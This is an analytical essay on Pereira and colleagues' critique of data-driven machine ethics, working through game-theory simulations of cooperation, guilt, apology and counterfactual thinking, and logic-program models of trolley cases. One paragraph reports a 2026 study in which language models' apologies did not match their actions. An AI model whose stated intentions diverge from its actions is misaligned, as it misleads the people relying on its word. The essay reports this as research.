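Pereira and colleagues then suggest that the solutions people most often adopt may be "evolutionarily sub-optimal". They don't define the phrase, but it can't simply mean that these solutions lose out in evolution, since widespread solutions have won so far. A better reading comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where confession spreads through a population even though it leaves everyone worse off. The population might keep to silence if its members had some further capacity, such as making enforceable promises. A record of what people usually do could therefore describe a population stuck in a bad arrangement. This worry is plausible for behaviour, but it applies less obviously to the Moral Machine, whose visitors judged accidents from the outside and had nothing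 to gain from their answers.

According to this argument, a model fitted to such solutions may also perpetuate their faults. To perpetuate a fault, a model must make it last longer than it otherwise would, not merely copy it. This could happen if a car maker fits a model once and never updates it, or if people come to treat the machine's choices as the standard. Designers can deal with the first risk by collecting new judgements. The second is harder, because the new judgements would come from people the machine had already influenced.

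The remaining premise is that moral behaviour comes from mental capacities that emerged under constraints as our species developed. A model fitted to verdicts contains neither the capacities nor the constraints, which explains the word "blind". Pereira and colleagues conclude that researchers should model both and see which kinds of behaviour become stable.

Without this premise, the argument would give a designer just as much reason to turn to moral philosophy, which Pereira and colleagues also reject. They write that criteria drawn from established theories, such as Kantian or egalitarian principles, "can be expected to exacerbate nascent injustices". They give no example, and this is the weakest step in the argument. They observe that a top-down model fixes its principles before anyone has explored how those principles work out in a group. That is a reason to test a principle in a simulation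 first, but it doesn't show that the principle would make injustice worse. They also use Kant themselves when they discuss guilt, where they support modelling intentions by citing his remark that ethics, unlike law, condemns a person merely for thinking of violating someone's rights.

### What "natural constraints" might mean

Pereira and colleagues never define "natural constraints" either. Their text allows at least four readings, which support different parts of the argument.

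Limited cognition is one constraint on moral agents. They can remember only so many encounters, and working out what someone else intends takes effort. This supports the claim that common solutions may be sub-optimal, because people who can't keep track of who has cheated them may settle for a worse arrangement than they could have had.

Agents are also uncertain about each other, because they can't observe intentions directly and their own actions sometimes go wrong by accident. This uncertainty is the best support for the argument that statistical models miss what constrains moral agents, at least as applied to the Moral Machine. Visitors to that site knew exactly who would die, and the dilemmas involved no other agent whose intentions mattered. More data of this kind could not show how people judge a harm that may or may not have been deliberate. But the fault is in the questionnaire rather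 than in statistical modelling, since a researcher could vary the agents' intentions and how certain the outcomes are, then fit a model to the new answers.

Scarce resources matter in the simulations because a limited population forces strategies to compete, and those that gain too little die out. This competition lets Pereira and colleagues call some solutions better than others, which the claim about sub-optimality requires, but it does little to show that any particular moral verdict is mistaken.

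Finally, a group has to be able to sustain its members' behavior even when some of them try to exploit the rest. This supports the claim that consensus is a poor guide, since people can agree on a rule that collapses in practice. In the surveys on self-driving cars, participants similarly approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but preferred not to buy them.

"Blind" is too strong on any of these readings, because recorded verdicts come from people who live under all these constraints, and a model fitted to them will carry traces of the constraints. For example, a model fitted to choices from countries with weaker legal institutions would reproduce their greater tolerance of illegal crossing, but nobody could learn from it whether that tolerance would last if the courts improved. The most defensible form of the charge seems to be that a fitted model can record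 the effects of a constraint without representing the constraint itself, so it is a poor guide to what people would think if the constraint changed.

### The simulations

Pereira and colleagues' alternative is a set of simulations that they and their collaborators had published over the previous decade. The 2021 paper reviews this work and states that it contains no new results. It reports no comparison with a statistical model of moral judgement, so its case against such models rests on the argument above, not a test.

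Most of the simulations use a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the partner a larger benefit *b*. After playing, an agent A compares its payoff, *f*(A), with that of a randomly chosen agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*(B) − *f*(A))))

where *β* measures how much success influences imitation. If *β* is 0, A in effect tosses a coin. If *β* is 1 and B is ahead by 1, A copies B about 73% of the time. The researchers add occasional mutations and calculate what share of the time the whole population spends using each strategy.

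This formula comes from statistical physics and resembles the curve that Noothigattu and colleagues used to convert the gap between two outcomes into the probability that a voter prefers one of them. Pereira and colleagues themselves describe the studies as using "fundamental statistical methods". But Noothigattu and colleagues estimated their weights from recorded judgements, whereas the simulations start from payoffs that the researchers chose.

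### Intention recognition

In repeated games, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. This works well until one of two such players defects by accident and they begin to retaliate against each other. In *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos gave agents a way to judge whether a defection reflects what the partner is generally like.

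Their agents use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how some variables influence others, with probabilities attached. Here a partner's trust influences the partner's intention, and the intention influences the partner's moves. The agent sees only the moves and reasons backwards. It also considers its own record, since a partner it has treated well has more reason to trust it. The calculation reduces to a short rule, which is to cooperate if

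*sP* + *Q* ≥ 0

*P* is the number of times the agent has recently cooperated with this partner minus the number of times it has defected. *Q* is the same figure for the partner, and *s* is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the agent's optimism. Suppose the agent remembers two rounds, *s* is 0.2, and both players have been cooperating until the partner defects. *P* is then 2 and *Q* is 0, so the total is 0.4 and the agent cooperates again, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated. If the partner defects a second time, *Q* falls to −2, the total falls to −1.6, and the agent stops cooperating.

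In one test, these agents shared a population of 100 with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, and 10% of moves went wrong. The population spent 91% of its time with everyone using intention recognition. When tit-for-tat players replaced the recognisers, the population spent 10% of its time with everyone playing tit-for-tat and 86% with everyone defecting. The two strategies perform alike without errors, so the advantage comes from handling uncertainty.

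"Intention" has a narrow meaning here. Han and colleagues say it amounts to a player's type, meaning how cooperative the player generally is. Moral philosophers often distinguish harm that someone intends from harm that someone merely foresees, and Pereira and colleagues mention this tradition when they explain why intentions matter. An agent that counts past defections can't draw that distinction. Recognising intentions can also involve fitting a model to records, since an agent can learn to do it from a collection of earlier games, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022).

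### Commitment

Strangers who meet only once have no record of each other's behavior, but they can make an agreement before they play. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models agents that may pay to propose a deal under which both players cooperate and anyone who breaks the deal compensates the other. If the partner refuses, the two don't play. Fake committers try to exploit proposers by accepting the deal and then defecting. Free-riders try to exploit them by cooperating when someone else proposes a deal but never paying to propose one themselves.

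The size of the compensation determines whether faking is profitable. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and brings the partner 4, and an agreement costs 0.4 to arrange. When two proposers meet, each earns 3 minus half the arrangement cost, or 2.8. A proposer who meets a faker loses 1.4 but receives the compensation, while the faker gains 4 and pays the compensation. Two fakers earn nothing from each other. In a population split evenly between proposers and fakers, proposers do better on average if the compensation is more than 1.3. Raising it much further makes little difference. If fakers sometimes escape payment, their average payment must exceed 1.3, so a faker who is caught half the time would have to owe more than 2.6.

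Because of free-riders, the cost of arranging the deal has to stay below two thirds of *b* − *c*, which is 2 in this example. If proposers insist on splitting the cost, the limit rises to 6.

Han and colleagues also simulated agents that make no agreement and pay to punish defectors afterwards. When both methods had low costs, punishers had to impose a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. Punishment worked better when agreements had high costs, though sharing the cost of an agreement removed much of this disadvantage. Agreements are also morally attractive in a way the payoffs don't capture, because only people who accepted the terms can be penalized.

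Later models combine commitment with intention recognition or reputation. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, agents first try to assess a partner's intention and propose a deal only if they remain unsure. *Words are not Wind* (2023) adds reputation to public commitments. High levels of cooperation evolved in almost all cases where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and making the arrangement. But when agents misperceived events 5% of the time, cooperation declined again where the benefits were very large.

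### Revenge and apology

Over a long relationship, somebody will eventually break an agreement by accident. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied what agents do next. At first, the agents had no means of apologising. The most successful ones proposed an agreement, kept to it, and defected for the rest of the game once it failed, a strategy the researchers call revenge. It did better than tit-for-tat or walking away. Populations in which agents could take revenge also cooperated more than populations without agreements, though these results don't settle whether revenge is morally right.

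The researchers then let an agent that had defected apologise by paying its partner, who would forgive it and continue the agreement. This helped only if the payment exceeded the cost of cooperating. With a smaller payment, an agent could defect and apologise in every round and still come out ahead, because defecting saved it that cost. Such agents then took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had produced. Apology worked best when the payment was more than the cost of cooperating but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. If the payment was far too large, revenge was again the better strategy.

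Pereira and colleagues describe a sufficiently costly apology as "sincere", but cost is not the only possible sign of sincerity. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which presents a separate evolutionary model, notes that apologies can also work if nobody can fake them, or if they are both costly and hard to fake.

### Guilt

Unlike an apology, which an agent makes to its partner, guilt occurs inside the agent. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent it with three quantities. A counter, *g*, starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. When *g* reaches the agent's threshold, *G*, the agent may act to relieve its guilt. Each act of relief lowers *g* by 1 and reduces the agent's payoff by *γ*, which represents self-punishment or an apology that brings the partner no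 material benefit. Guilt begins with the first offence if *G* is 0 and never occurs if *G* is infinite. The researchers say they treat emotions as strategies, without any subjective experience. They took the idea partly from a design for battlefield robots that disables a robot's weapons when its guilt score gets too high.

The guilt-prone agents of most interest defect in the first round, pay for their guilt, and cooperate from then on. The researchers tried two versions. In one, these agents feel guilty whatever the partner does. In the other, they feel guilty only if the partner cooperated, or defected and showed guilt as well. Over ten rounds, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *γ* = 1.1, the formulas give these average payoffs per round:

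| | Guilt regardless of the partner | Guilt that responds to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone agent with another guilt-prone agent | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Guilt-prone agent with an unrepentant defector | −1.01 | 0 |
| Unrepentant defector with a guilt-prone agent | 1.80 | 0 |
| Unrepentant defector with another defector | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, a guilt-prone agent that meets an unrepentant defector feels guilty after one round and starts cooperating. The defector then exploits it for nine rounds, and defectors take over. In the second version, the guilt-prone agent feels no guilt when it sees that the defector shows no remorse, so it keeps defecting. The defector gains nothing from it, while guilt-prone agents still gain from each other.

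Responsive guilt also has to cost the right amount. The researchers show that it can hold its own against both kinds of defector if

*c* < *γ* < (*Ω* − 1)(*b* − *c*)

where *Ω* is the number of rounds. With the payoffs above, *γ* must lie between 1 and 9. If guilt costs less than cooperating, an agent can keep defecting and pay for its guilt each time, which is much like pretending to be sorry. If guilt costs more than the remaining nine rounds of cooperation can bring in, it isn't worth feeling. These limits come from comparing strategies in pairs. When all the strategies competed at once, responsive guilt was the most common only when *γ* was between about 1 and 1.5. The range widened to between about 1 and 5 when the benefit was four times the cost. A higher threshold makes matters worse, because agents commit more offences before they reform. With *G* at 5, the upper limit falls from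 9 to 4.

The model represents remorse better than conscience. Pereira and colleagues argue in the 2021 review that people often behave well because they expect to feel guilty otherwise, but in these simulations guilt has an effect only after an agent has done wrong.

The 2017 model left out the effort of responding to a partner's guilt. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) added a payoff penalty for that effort and let responsive and unresponsive guilt compete in the same population. When everyone could meet everyone else, the population tended to cycle. Agents with responsive guilt lost ground to agents with unresponsive guilt, who avoided the penalty. Defectors then exploited the unresponsive agents, and responsive guilt displaced the defectors. Unresponsive guilt never became established.

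The results changed when agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network. On a grid where each of 900 agents had four neighbours, responsive guilt prevailed over a much wider range of guilt costs, from about 1 to 8, provided the benefit and the cost of monitoring others were low. In networks with a few highly connected agents and a larger benefit, unresponsive guilt became common too, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that shielded them from defectors. The claim that guilt must respond to the partner's guilt therefore holds for fully mixed populations but not for all. On the grid with the larger benefit, cooperators who felt no guilt often dominated, so guilt was not always necessary, and the network itself probably accounted for much of the cooperation.

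Responsive guilt also depends on agents being able to tell whether a partner is really sorry. The 2017 model treats an apology as an honest signal, which is a strong assumption for machines that can produce any text. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines language models playing a game where they can apologise, offer compensation and then choose whether to cooperate. Their messages didn't always match their actions. In some exchanges, a model paid compensation while proposing an option that did not count as cooperation under the game's payoffs. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common the mismatch is, but they suggest that an agent relying on such a model's apologies could be exploited in the same way as one with unresponsive guilt.

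## Counterfactual thinking in a group, worked through

In most of the simulations described so far, agents change strategy by copying someone who is doing better. Pereira and colleagues give "psychologically realistic counterfactual reasoning in group dynamics" as an example of what they would use instead of statistical models. The phrase refers to a model in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (Pereira and Santos, 2019), which compares agents who imitate with agents who ask what they would have earned by choosing differently. The model is small enough to work through completely, and doing so suggests that much of the extra cooperation comes from agents' errors rather than from their reasoning.

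### The stag hunt

The model starts from a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Anyone can catch a hare alone, but it takes two to catch a stag. Hunter A's payoffs are:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt has no dominant strategy, because each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other. It therefore has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither hunter would gain by changing his choice alone. Both do better if they both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer, because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

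After each round, a counterfactual thinker asks, "Had I played differently, would I have obtained a better payoff than I did?" He assumes the other hunter would have done the same. If he waited for the stag alone, he got 0 and could have had 3, so he switches to hare. If he caught a hare while his partner waited for the stag, he got 3 and could have had 4, so he switches to stag. If both hunted hare, each got 3 and would have got 0 by switching, so neither changes.

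Pereira and Santos's rule doesn't let players reason about which equilibrium has the higher payoff, although they suggest that counterfactual thinking does. To compare the two equilibria, a hunter would have to imagine both hunters choosing differently, but under the rule he imagines changing only his own choice. Two hunters who both choose hare will therefore keep choosing it unless one of them makes a mistake.

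### A group with a threshold

Many joint projects need more than two people, and Pereira and Santos mention Wikipedia and action on climate change. In their group version, each of *N* people decides whether to pay a cost *c* into a common pool. If at least *M* of them contribute, the pool is multiplied by *F* and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. If fewer than *M* contribute, the money is lost. With *j* contributors, the payoffs are:

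- for a non-contributor, *jFc*/*N* if *j* ≥ *M*, and 0 otherwise
- for a contributor, the same amount minus *c*

In the main example, *N* is 6, *M* is 3, *F* is 5.5 and *c* is 1. If two others contribute and you join them, the pool of 3 grows to 16.5, your share is 2.75, and you are left with 1.75 after paying your contribution. If you don't join them, the project fails and you get nothing. The full set of payoffs is:

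| Other contributors | You contribute | You don't | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.75 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 3.67 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.58 | −0.08 |

Contributing pays only when your contribution decides whether the project succeeds. If the project fails even with your contribution, you lose all of it. If the project would succeed without you, you get back 5.5/6, or about 0.92, of the 1 you put in. A single group of six therefore has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which exactly three people do.

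### From one group to a population

In the model, groups of six form at random from a population of *Z* = 50 agents rather than staying fixed. The model uses each strategy's average payoff over all the groups that could form.

Suppose 10 people in the population contribute and you are not one of them. Your five partners will include exactly two contributors about 22% of the time, fewer than two 73% of the time, and more than two 5% of the time. If we weight the gains in the table by these chances, you would lose 0.36 on average by starting to contribute. With 20 contributors, you would gain 0.30, because your contribution would more often make the difference. Starting to contribute gives you an average gain when between 15 and 38 of the other 49 people contribute.

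### Two ways to revise a strategy

At each step, one agent reconsiders its strategy. An imitator follows the copying rule from the earlier simulations, comparing its average payoff with another agent's. A counterfactual thinker compares its average payoff with what it would have averaged had it made the other choice while everyone else stayed the same. It switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*(other choice) − *f*(actual choice))))

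Pereira and Santos set *β* to 5 for both rules. They also had each agent ignore its payoffs and try a random strategy 1% of the time.

The two rules can lead to opposite choices. With 16 contributors, non-contributors average 0.55 and contributors 0.52, so an imitator will tend to stop contributing. But a non-contributor who switched would become the 17th contributor and average 0.67. Imitators miss this because they compare people in slightly different situations. A non-contributor can meet all 16 contributors, but a contributor can meet only the other 15.

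Counterfactual thinkers also don't need an example to follow, so they can consider contributing even when nobody else does.

To see where each rule leads, Pereira and Santos calculate a learning gradient. For any number of contributors, this is the probability that the next step adds one minus the probability that it removes one. If the gradient is positive, the number tends to rise. Under both rules it is negative when there are few contributors, turns positive at a tipping point, and turns negative again at a higher number, where the population tends to settle into a stable mix. (Because of random exploration, it is also slightly positive when there are no contributors at all.)

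Pereira and Santos plot the gradients, and their formulas give the exact positions of the tipping point and the stable mix. The tipping point lies between 16 and 17 contributors for imitators, but between 11 and 12 for counterfactual thinkers. The stable mix is at 34 or 35 contributors under either rule, so counterfactual thinking makes the cooperative state easier to reach but does not increase the number of contributors in it.

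Because agents sometimes make mistakes, the number of contributors never stays fixed forever. The stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends at each number in the long run. It can be calculated from the fact that moves up and down between neighbouring numbers are equally frequent in the long run. If a population with 20 contributors is twice as likely to gain one as a population with 21 is to lose one, the population will spend twice as much time at 21 as at 20.

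### The results

Imitators spend most of their time with few contributors, while counterfactual thinkers spend most of theirs in the stable mix. Pereira and Santos say this is because individuals can recognise the poor outcome of missing the threshold and react to it.

They also let agents use both rules, imitating with probability *χ* and thinking counterfactually the rest of the time. Cooperation was high even when counterfactual thinking was rare. One likely reason is that counterfactual thinkers have much more influence when contributors are scarce. If we ignore random exploration, a step in a population with 5 contributors adds a sixth contributor 1.6% of the time under counterfactual thinking, but only 0.1% under imitation. The chances of losing one are similar, at about 10% and 9%.

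Pereira and Santos conclude that a small fraction of artificial agents that think counterfactually could lead a population of human imitators to cooperate. This conclusion goes further than their model, in which every agent occasionally thinks counterfactually and no separate minority always does. They acknowledge that a model with two distinct populations should confirm the result.

The rule also requires agents to know the average payoff they would have received across all the groups they might have joined, which Pereira and Santos call "a strong assumption". They describe the rule as an early form of myopic best response, in which an agent chooses whatever would give it the highest payoff if nobody else changed. They also call it egotistic, since the agent considers only its own payoff. Pereira and colleagues' later description of this reasoning as psychologically realistic is therefore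 generous, though it would take experiments to find out whether people revise their choices this way.

### How much of the effect comes from error

If nobody contributes, anyone who starts will lose 1, so a counterfactual thinker who always judged this correctly would never switch. The first contributors appear through mistaken switches, which happen about 0.7% of the time with *β* at 5, and through random exploration, which adds another 1%.

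Error also helps to explain why the tipping point is so low. With 12 contributors, a non-contributor would lose 0.18 on average by switching and switches only 29% of the time, while a contributor would gain by stopping and stops 79% of the time. But because there are 38 non-contributors, the next step without exploration is that someone mistakenly starts contributing 22% of the time and that someone correctly stops 19% of the time. The number of contributors therefore tends to rise, even though a contributor would still do better by stopping.

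The stationary distribution shows how much depends on this. Without random exploration, the time that counterfactual thinkers spend with *k* contributors, divided by the time they spend with none, is

*C*(50, *k*) × e^(*βS*(*k*))

*C*(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 50, and *S*(*k*) is the sum of the average gains of the first *k* contributors as they join one after another. The first 15 lose a total of 8.9 and the next 24 gain only 5.4, so *S*(*k*) never rises above zero. The payoff term by itself therefore favours a population without contributors.

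Cooperation prevails at *β* = 5 because there are nearly five trillion ways to have 34 contributors and only one way to have none. Agents who often err will drift into the states that can arise in the most ways. As *β* rises, their judgement improves and the number of ways matters less. At about *β* = 8, the population divides its time roughly equally between the stable mix and having almost no contributors. At *β* = 10, it spends more than 99% of its time with almost no contributors. Without random exploration, agents who judge their own interests better cooperate less. If exploration stays at 1%, cooperation survives at *β* = 10, although exploration is itself a form of error.

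The stationary distribution also does not show how long a population may take to change. At the published settings, the formulas imply that counterfactual thinkers who start with no contributors need about ten million steps on average to get past the tipping point, or about 200,000 revisions per member. Such long waits are a known problem with this kind of analysis. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a finding by the economist Glenn Ellison that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population from one stable state to another. Over a more realistic period, the choice of rule matters mainly for populations that start between the two tipping points, with 12 to 16 contributors, because imitators in that range tend to stop contributing while counterfactual thinkers tend to keep going.

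### Which equilibrium lasts

Economists had studied noisy best response long before the 2019 model. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed populations whose members usually move towards the more successful strategy but sometimes change at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium, which economists call stochastically stable, typically prevails almost all the time.

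In a symmetric game with two choices and two equilibria, Mailath and colleagues found that large populations end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. A choice is risk-dominant if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. With the payoffs above, stag earns an average of 2 against such a partner and hare earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag does better than hunting hare only if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag, so it takes far more mistakes to move a population from hare to stag than to move it back. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant choice is stochastically stable under best response with uniform mistakes on any network, so letting hunters meet only their neighbours wouldn't change this result.

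Pereira and Santos's rule is a kind of noisy best response, so in their two-person example counterfactual thinkers would settle on hare. Imitators might do better. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, paired players at random and had strategies spread according to their actual average success in those pairings. As mutations became rare, the population settled on the equilibrium that was best for everyone, which would be stag in this example. However, *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* found that a population can shift from the efficient equilibrium to the risk-dominant one as it grows.

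The classic results don't settle the threshold game, because risk dominance has no single accepted version for larger groups, as *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) points out. The answer depends on which mistakes are likely. If all mistakes are equally likely, the state that takes more mistakes to leave is the one that lasts. Starting from no contributors, 15 people must contribute by mistake before contributing becomes the better choice. The cooperative state has 39 contributors when agents hardly ever err, and 24 of them must stop by mistake to end it, so cooperation lasts. But in the formula that Pereira and Santos use, mistakes are rarer when they lose the agent more. The first people to contribute lose almost 1 each, while those who stop contributing lose at most 0.36. If errors come only from this formula and become very rare, the population ends up with no contributors.

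The same game can therefore favour either outcome, depending on an assumption about error that has little to do with counterfactual thinking. *Coalitional stochastic stability* describes a general proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that, with suitably chosen mutation rates, any stable state can become the one that lasts. The researchers' finding thus depends more on its settings than their broad conclusion about coordination suggests.

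### Changing the counterfactual

A different counterfactual question could lead hunters to choose stag instead of hare. In *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) argue that rational players in identical positions should expect each other to reason alike and adopt the same strategy. Each player then asks which strategy would be best if both used it. If each hunts stag with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 4*p*² + 3(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1, so both hunt stag.

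The same reasoning supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists have long objected that earlier versions of the idea rule out outcomes in which players choose differently, and so turn two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can still choose differently, because when the temptation to defect is very high, the best shared strategy is to choose at random. But the argument requires players to believe that others think as they do, which is hard to keep believing when 10 people contribute and 40 visibly don't.

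Hunters could also change their choices together. In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015), groups of players can revise their choices jointly when all of them would gain. In two-player coordination games, this always selects the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if one exists. Real hunters would need some way to agree, which the commitment models provide.

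Pereira and Santos mention that a more sophisticated thinker would also make sure that its partner was no worse off. Caring about the partner can matter a great deal in a stag hunt. If a hunter values the sum of both payoffs, two stag hunters are worth 8, two hare hunters 6, and a mismatched pair 3. Stag is then risk-dominant, because this hunter does better by hunting stag whenever the partner is more than 3/8 likely to do so, compared with 3/4 for a selfish hunter. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) reports a similar advantage for artificial agents that learn by playing. This suggests that concern for others may promote cooperation in a stag hunt more than counterfactual thinking does.

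### Games without a threshold

When *M* is 1, the threshold disappears and the game becomes an ordinary public goods problem. Pereira and Santos write that the two rules are then equivalent and that the population tends only toward universal defection. They don't show the data, and their formulas don't give this result at the settings of the main example. Contributing always loses 0.08 on average, so little that a non-contributor with *β* at 5 switches about 40% of the time. The gradient for counterfactual thinkers reaches zero at about 20 contributors out of 50, compared with about one for imitators. If *F* is 3 instead of 5.5, the loss is 0.5 and only about 8% contribute, which is closer to what Pereira and Santos describe. The extra cooperation at *F* = 5.5 is again due to error, since every switch to contributing is a small loss.

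Later researchers have studied nearly the same rule under the name "introspection dynamics", which Marta Couto, Stefano Giaimo and Christian Hilbe gave it in 2022. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) make the closest comparison with imitation, using a public good that has no threshold and to which people can contribute different amounts. They prove that if every defector always earns more than every cooperator, imitation cannot keep more than half the population cooperating on average in the long run.

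The limit holds even when contributing is in everyone's own interest. Suppose six people can each contribute 1, and *F* is 7. Each contribution returns 7/6 to the person who made it, so each person gains by contributing, whatever the others do. But everyone receives the same share of the pool, so those who keep their money end up 1 ahead of those who contribute. Imitators see that non-contributors are richer and copy them. A counterfactual thinker contributes because it compares its earnings with what it would have earned by choosing differently.

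Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run outcome for 28,000 combinations of settings under each of two imitation rules and under introspection. Cooperation never exceeded one half under imitation. Under introspection, it did so in 90% of cases where *F* was greater than *N*, and in none where *F* was smaller. In populations that mixed introspection with an imitation rule, adding introspective players reduced cooperation when *F* was smaller than *N*. This is better evidence for counterfactual thinking than the 2019 result, because the advantage comes from agents judging their interests correctly. But the advantage arises where a person's interest doesn't conflict with the group's, so it doesn't show that counterfactual thinking overcomes the temptation to free-ride. The proof also doesn't cover the threshold game, where contributors sometimes earn more on average than non-contributors.

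The rule helps in at least one game that has such a conflict but no threshold, the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Each has a reason to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) found that introspection can nevertheless lead to high claims over a wide range of values of *β*. The players consider one randomly chosen alternative claim at a time, which assumes less of human thought than working out the best reply.

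Pereira and Santos set *β* to 5 without evidence of how accurately people judge what they would have earned, although a higher value can reverse their main result when there is no random exploration. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) treats this sensitivity to payoffs as a trait that can evolve. Letting it evolve in the threshold game is a natural next step, and would show whether selection favours agents imprecise enough to keep cooperation going.

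## Models of how one person reaches a moral judgement

A second group of psychologically grounded models represents a single judge who looks at an act and decides whether it was permissible. These models can produce a verdict on a trolley case. The simulations cannot, because their agents revise their own behaviour but never judge what somebody else did. Pereira built some of the single-judge models too, with the computer scientist Ari Saptawijaya.

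### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

People tend to give opposite verdicts on two trolley cases that involve the same number of deaths. In both, a trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, a bystander can shove a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop it but kill him. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, cite research in which people from varied backgrounds mostly accepted the first act and condemned the second, but had trouble explaining why.

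These answers fit the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In its modern form, the doctrine permits harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about a greater good, but not as the intended means to that good. The man on the side track dies because he happens to be where the trolley goes, whereas the man on the bridge dies because the bystander uses his body to stop it.

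To apply the doctrine, a machine has to tell a means from a side effect. In a later paper, *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya do this with a counterfactual. If someone performs an action to reach a goal *G*, and the action has a morally wrong effect *E*, the program evaluates this statement:

*If not E had been true, then not G would have been true.*

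If the statement holds, the goal depended on the harm, so the harm was a means and the action is impermissible. If the goal would have come about anyway, the harm was a side effect and the action is permissible. (The counterfactual thinkers of the previous section ask a different question, which is whether they would have earned more by choosing differently.)

The researchers write each case as a logic program, which is a list of rules saying what is true if something else is true. The switch case needs three:

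- the five survive if the trolley leaves the main track
- the trolley leaves the main track if the bystander throws the switch
- the trolley hits the man if it leaves the main track

The program evaluates the counterfactual in three steps, following Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. It first infers what must have happened to produce the known facts, here that the bystander threw the switch. It then sets "the trolley hits the man" to false, overriding any rule that implies it, and changes nothing else. Finally, it recomputes the consequences. The trolley has still left the main track, so the five survive even when the man is not hit, which means his death was a side effect.

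The footbridge case has different rules:

- the five survive if the trolley hits the man
- the trolley hits the man if he is on the track
- he is on the track if the bystander shoves him

With "the trolley hits the man" made false, no rule lets the five survive, so the harm was a means.

Pereira and Saptawijaya describe the switch case only in words and don't run the footbridge case in that paper. These two programs follow the pattern of their first example, a pair of bombings. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Only terror bombing fails the test, because the war would not have ended if the civilians had survived, whereas in the tactical case it still would have.

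The second step is necessary because, in ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Since the trolley did hit the man, any statement beginning "if the trolley did not hit the man" would be true. The first step matters because the answer depends on which explanation of the facts the program uses. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and it burns. If a storm was the only cause, there would have been no fire without the lightning. If somebody had also lit a barbecue there, the forest would have burned anyway.

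### How well the test matches people's verdicts

The earlier paper lists six trolley cases with the verdict that most people reportedly give. It handles them by another method, but it is easy to apply the later test to them by hand:

| Case | What saves the five | Would they survive if the trolley missed the man? | Result of the test | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley takes a parallel track | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
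| Footbridge | A bystander shoves a man in front of it | No | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Drop man | A switch drops a man in front of it | No | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | A switch brings down a footbridge with a man on it | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
| Man in front | A heavy object on a side track slows it, and a man is standing in front of the object | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
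| Loop | A man on a looping side track slows it | No | Impermissible | Impermissible |

All six match. In every case one man dies and five live, so a model based only on who dies, like the voting system for cars, would have to treat them all alike. This is a success for the psychological approach, though a statistician could reply that "the harm was a means" is just another feature to add.

The verdict on the loop case is less settled than the table suggests. The side track rejoins the main one, so if the man weren't there, the trolley would come round and kill the five anyway. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them. Yet the later paper cites a psychological study in which 56% of respondents thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and adds that most moral philosophers also think so. If people are split this evenly, any rule that gives a single verdict will fail to match the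 judgement of about half of them.

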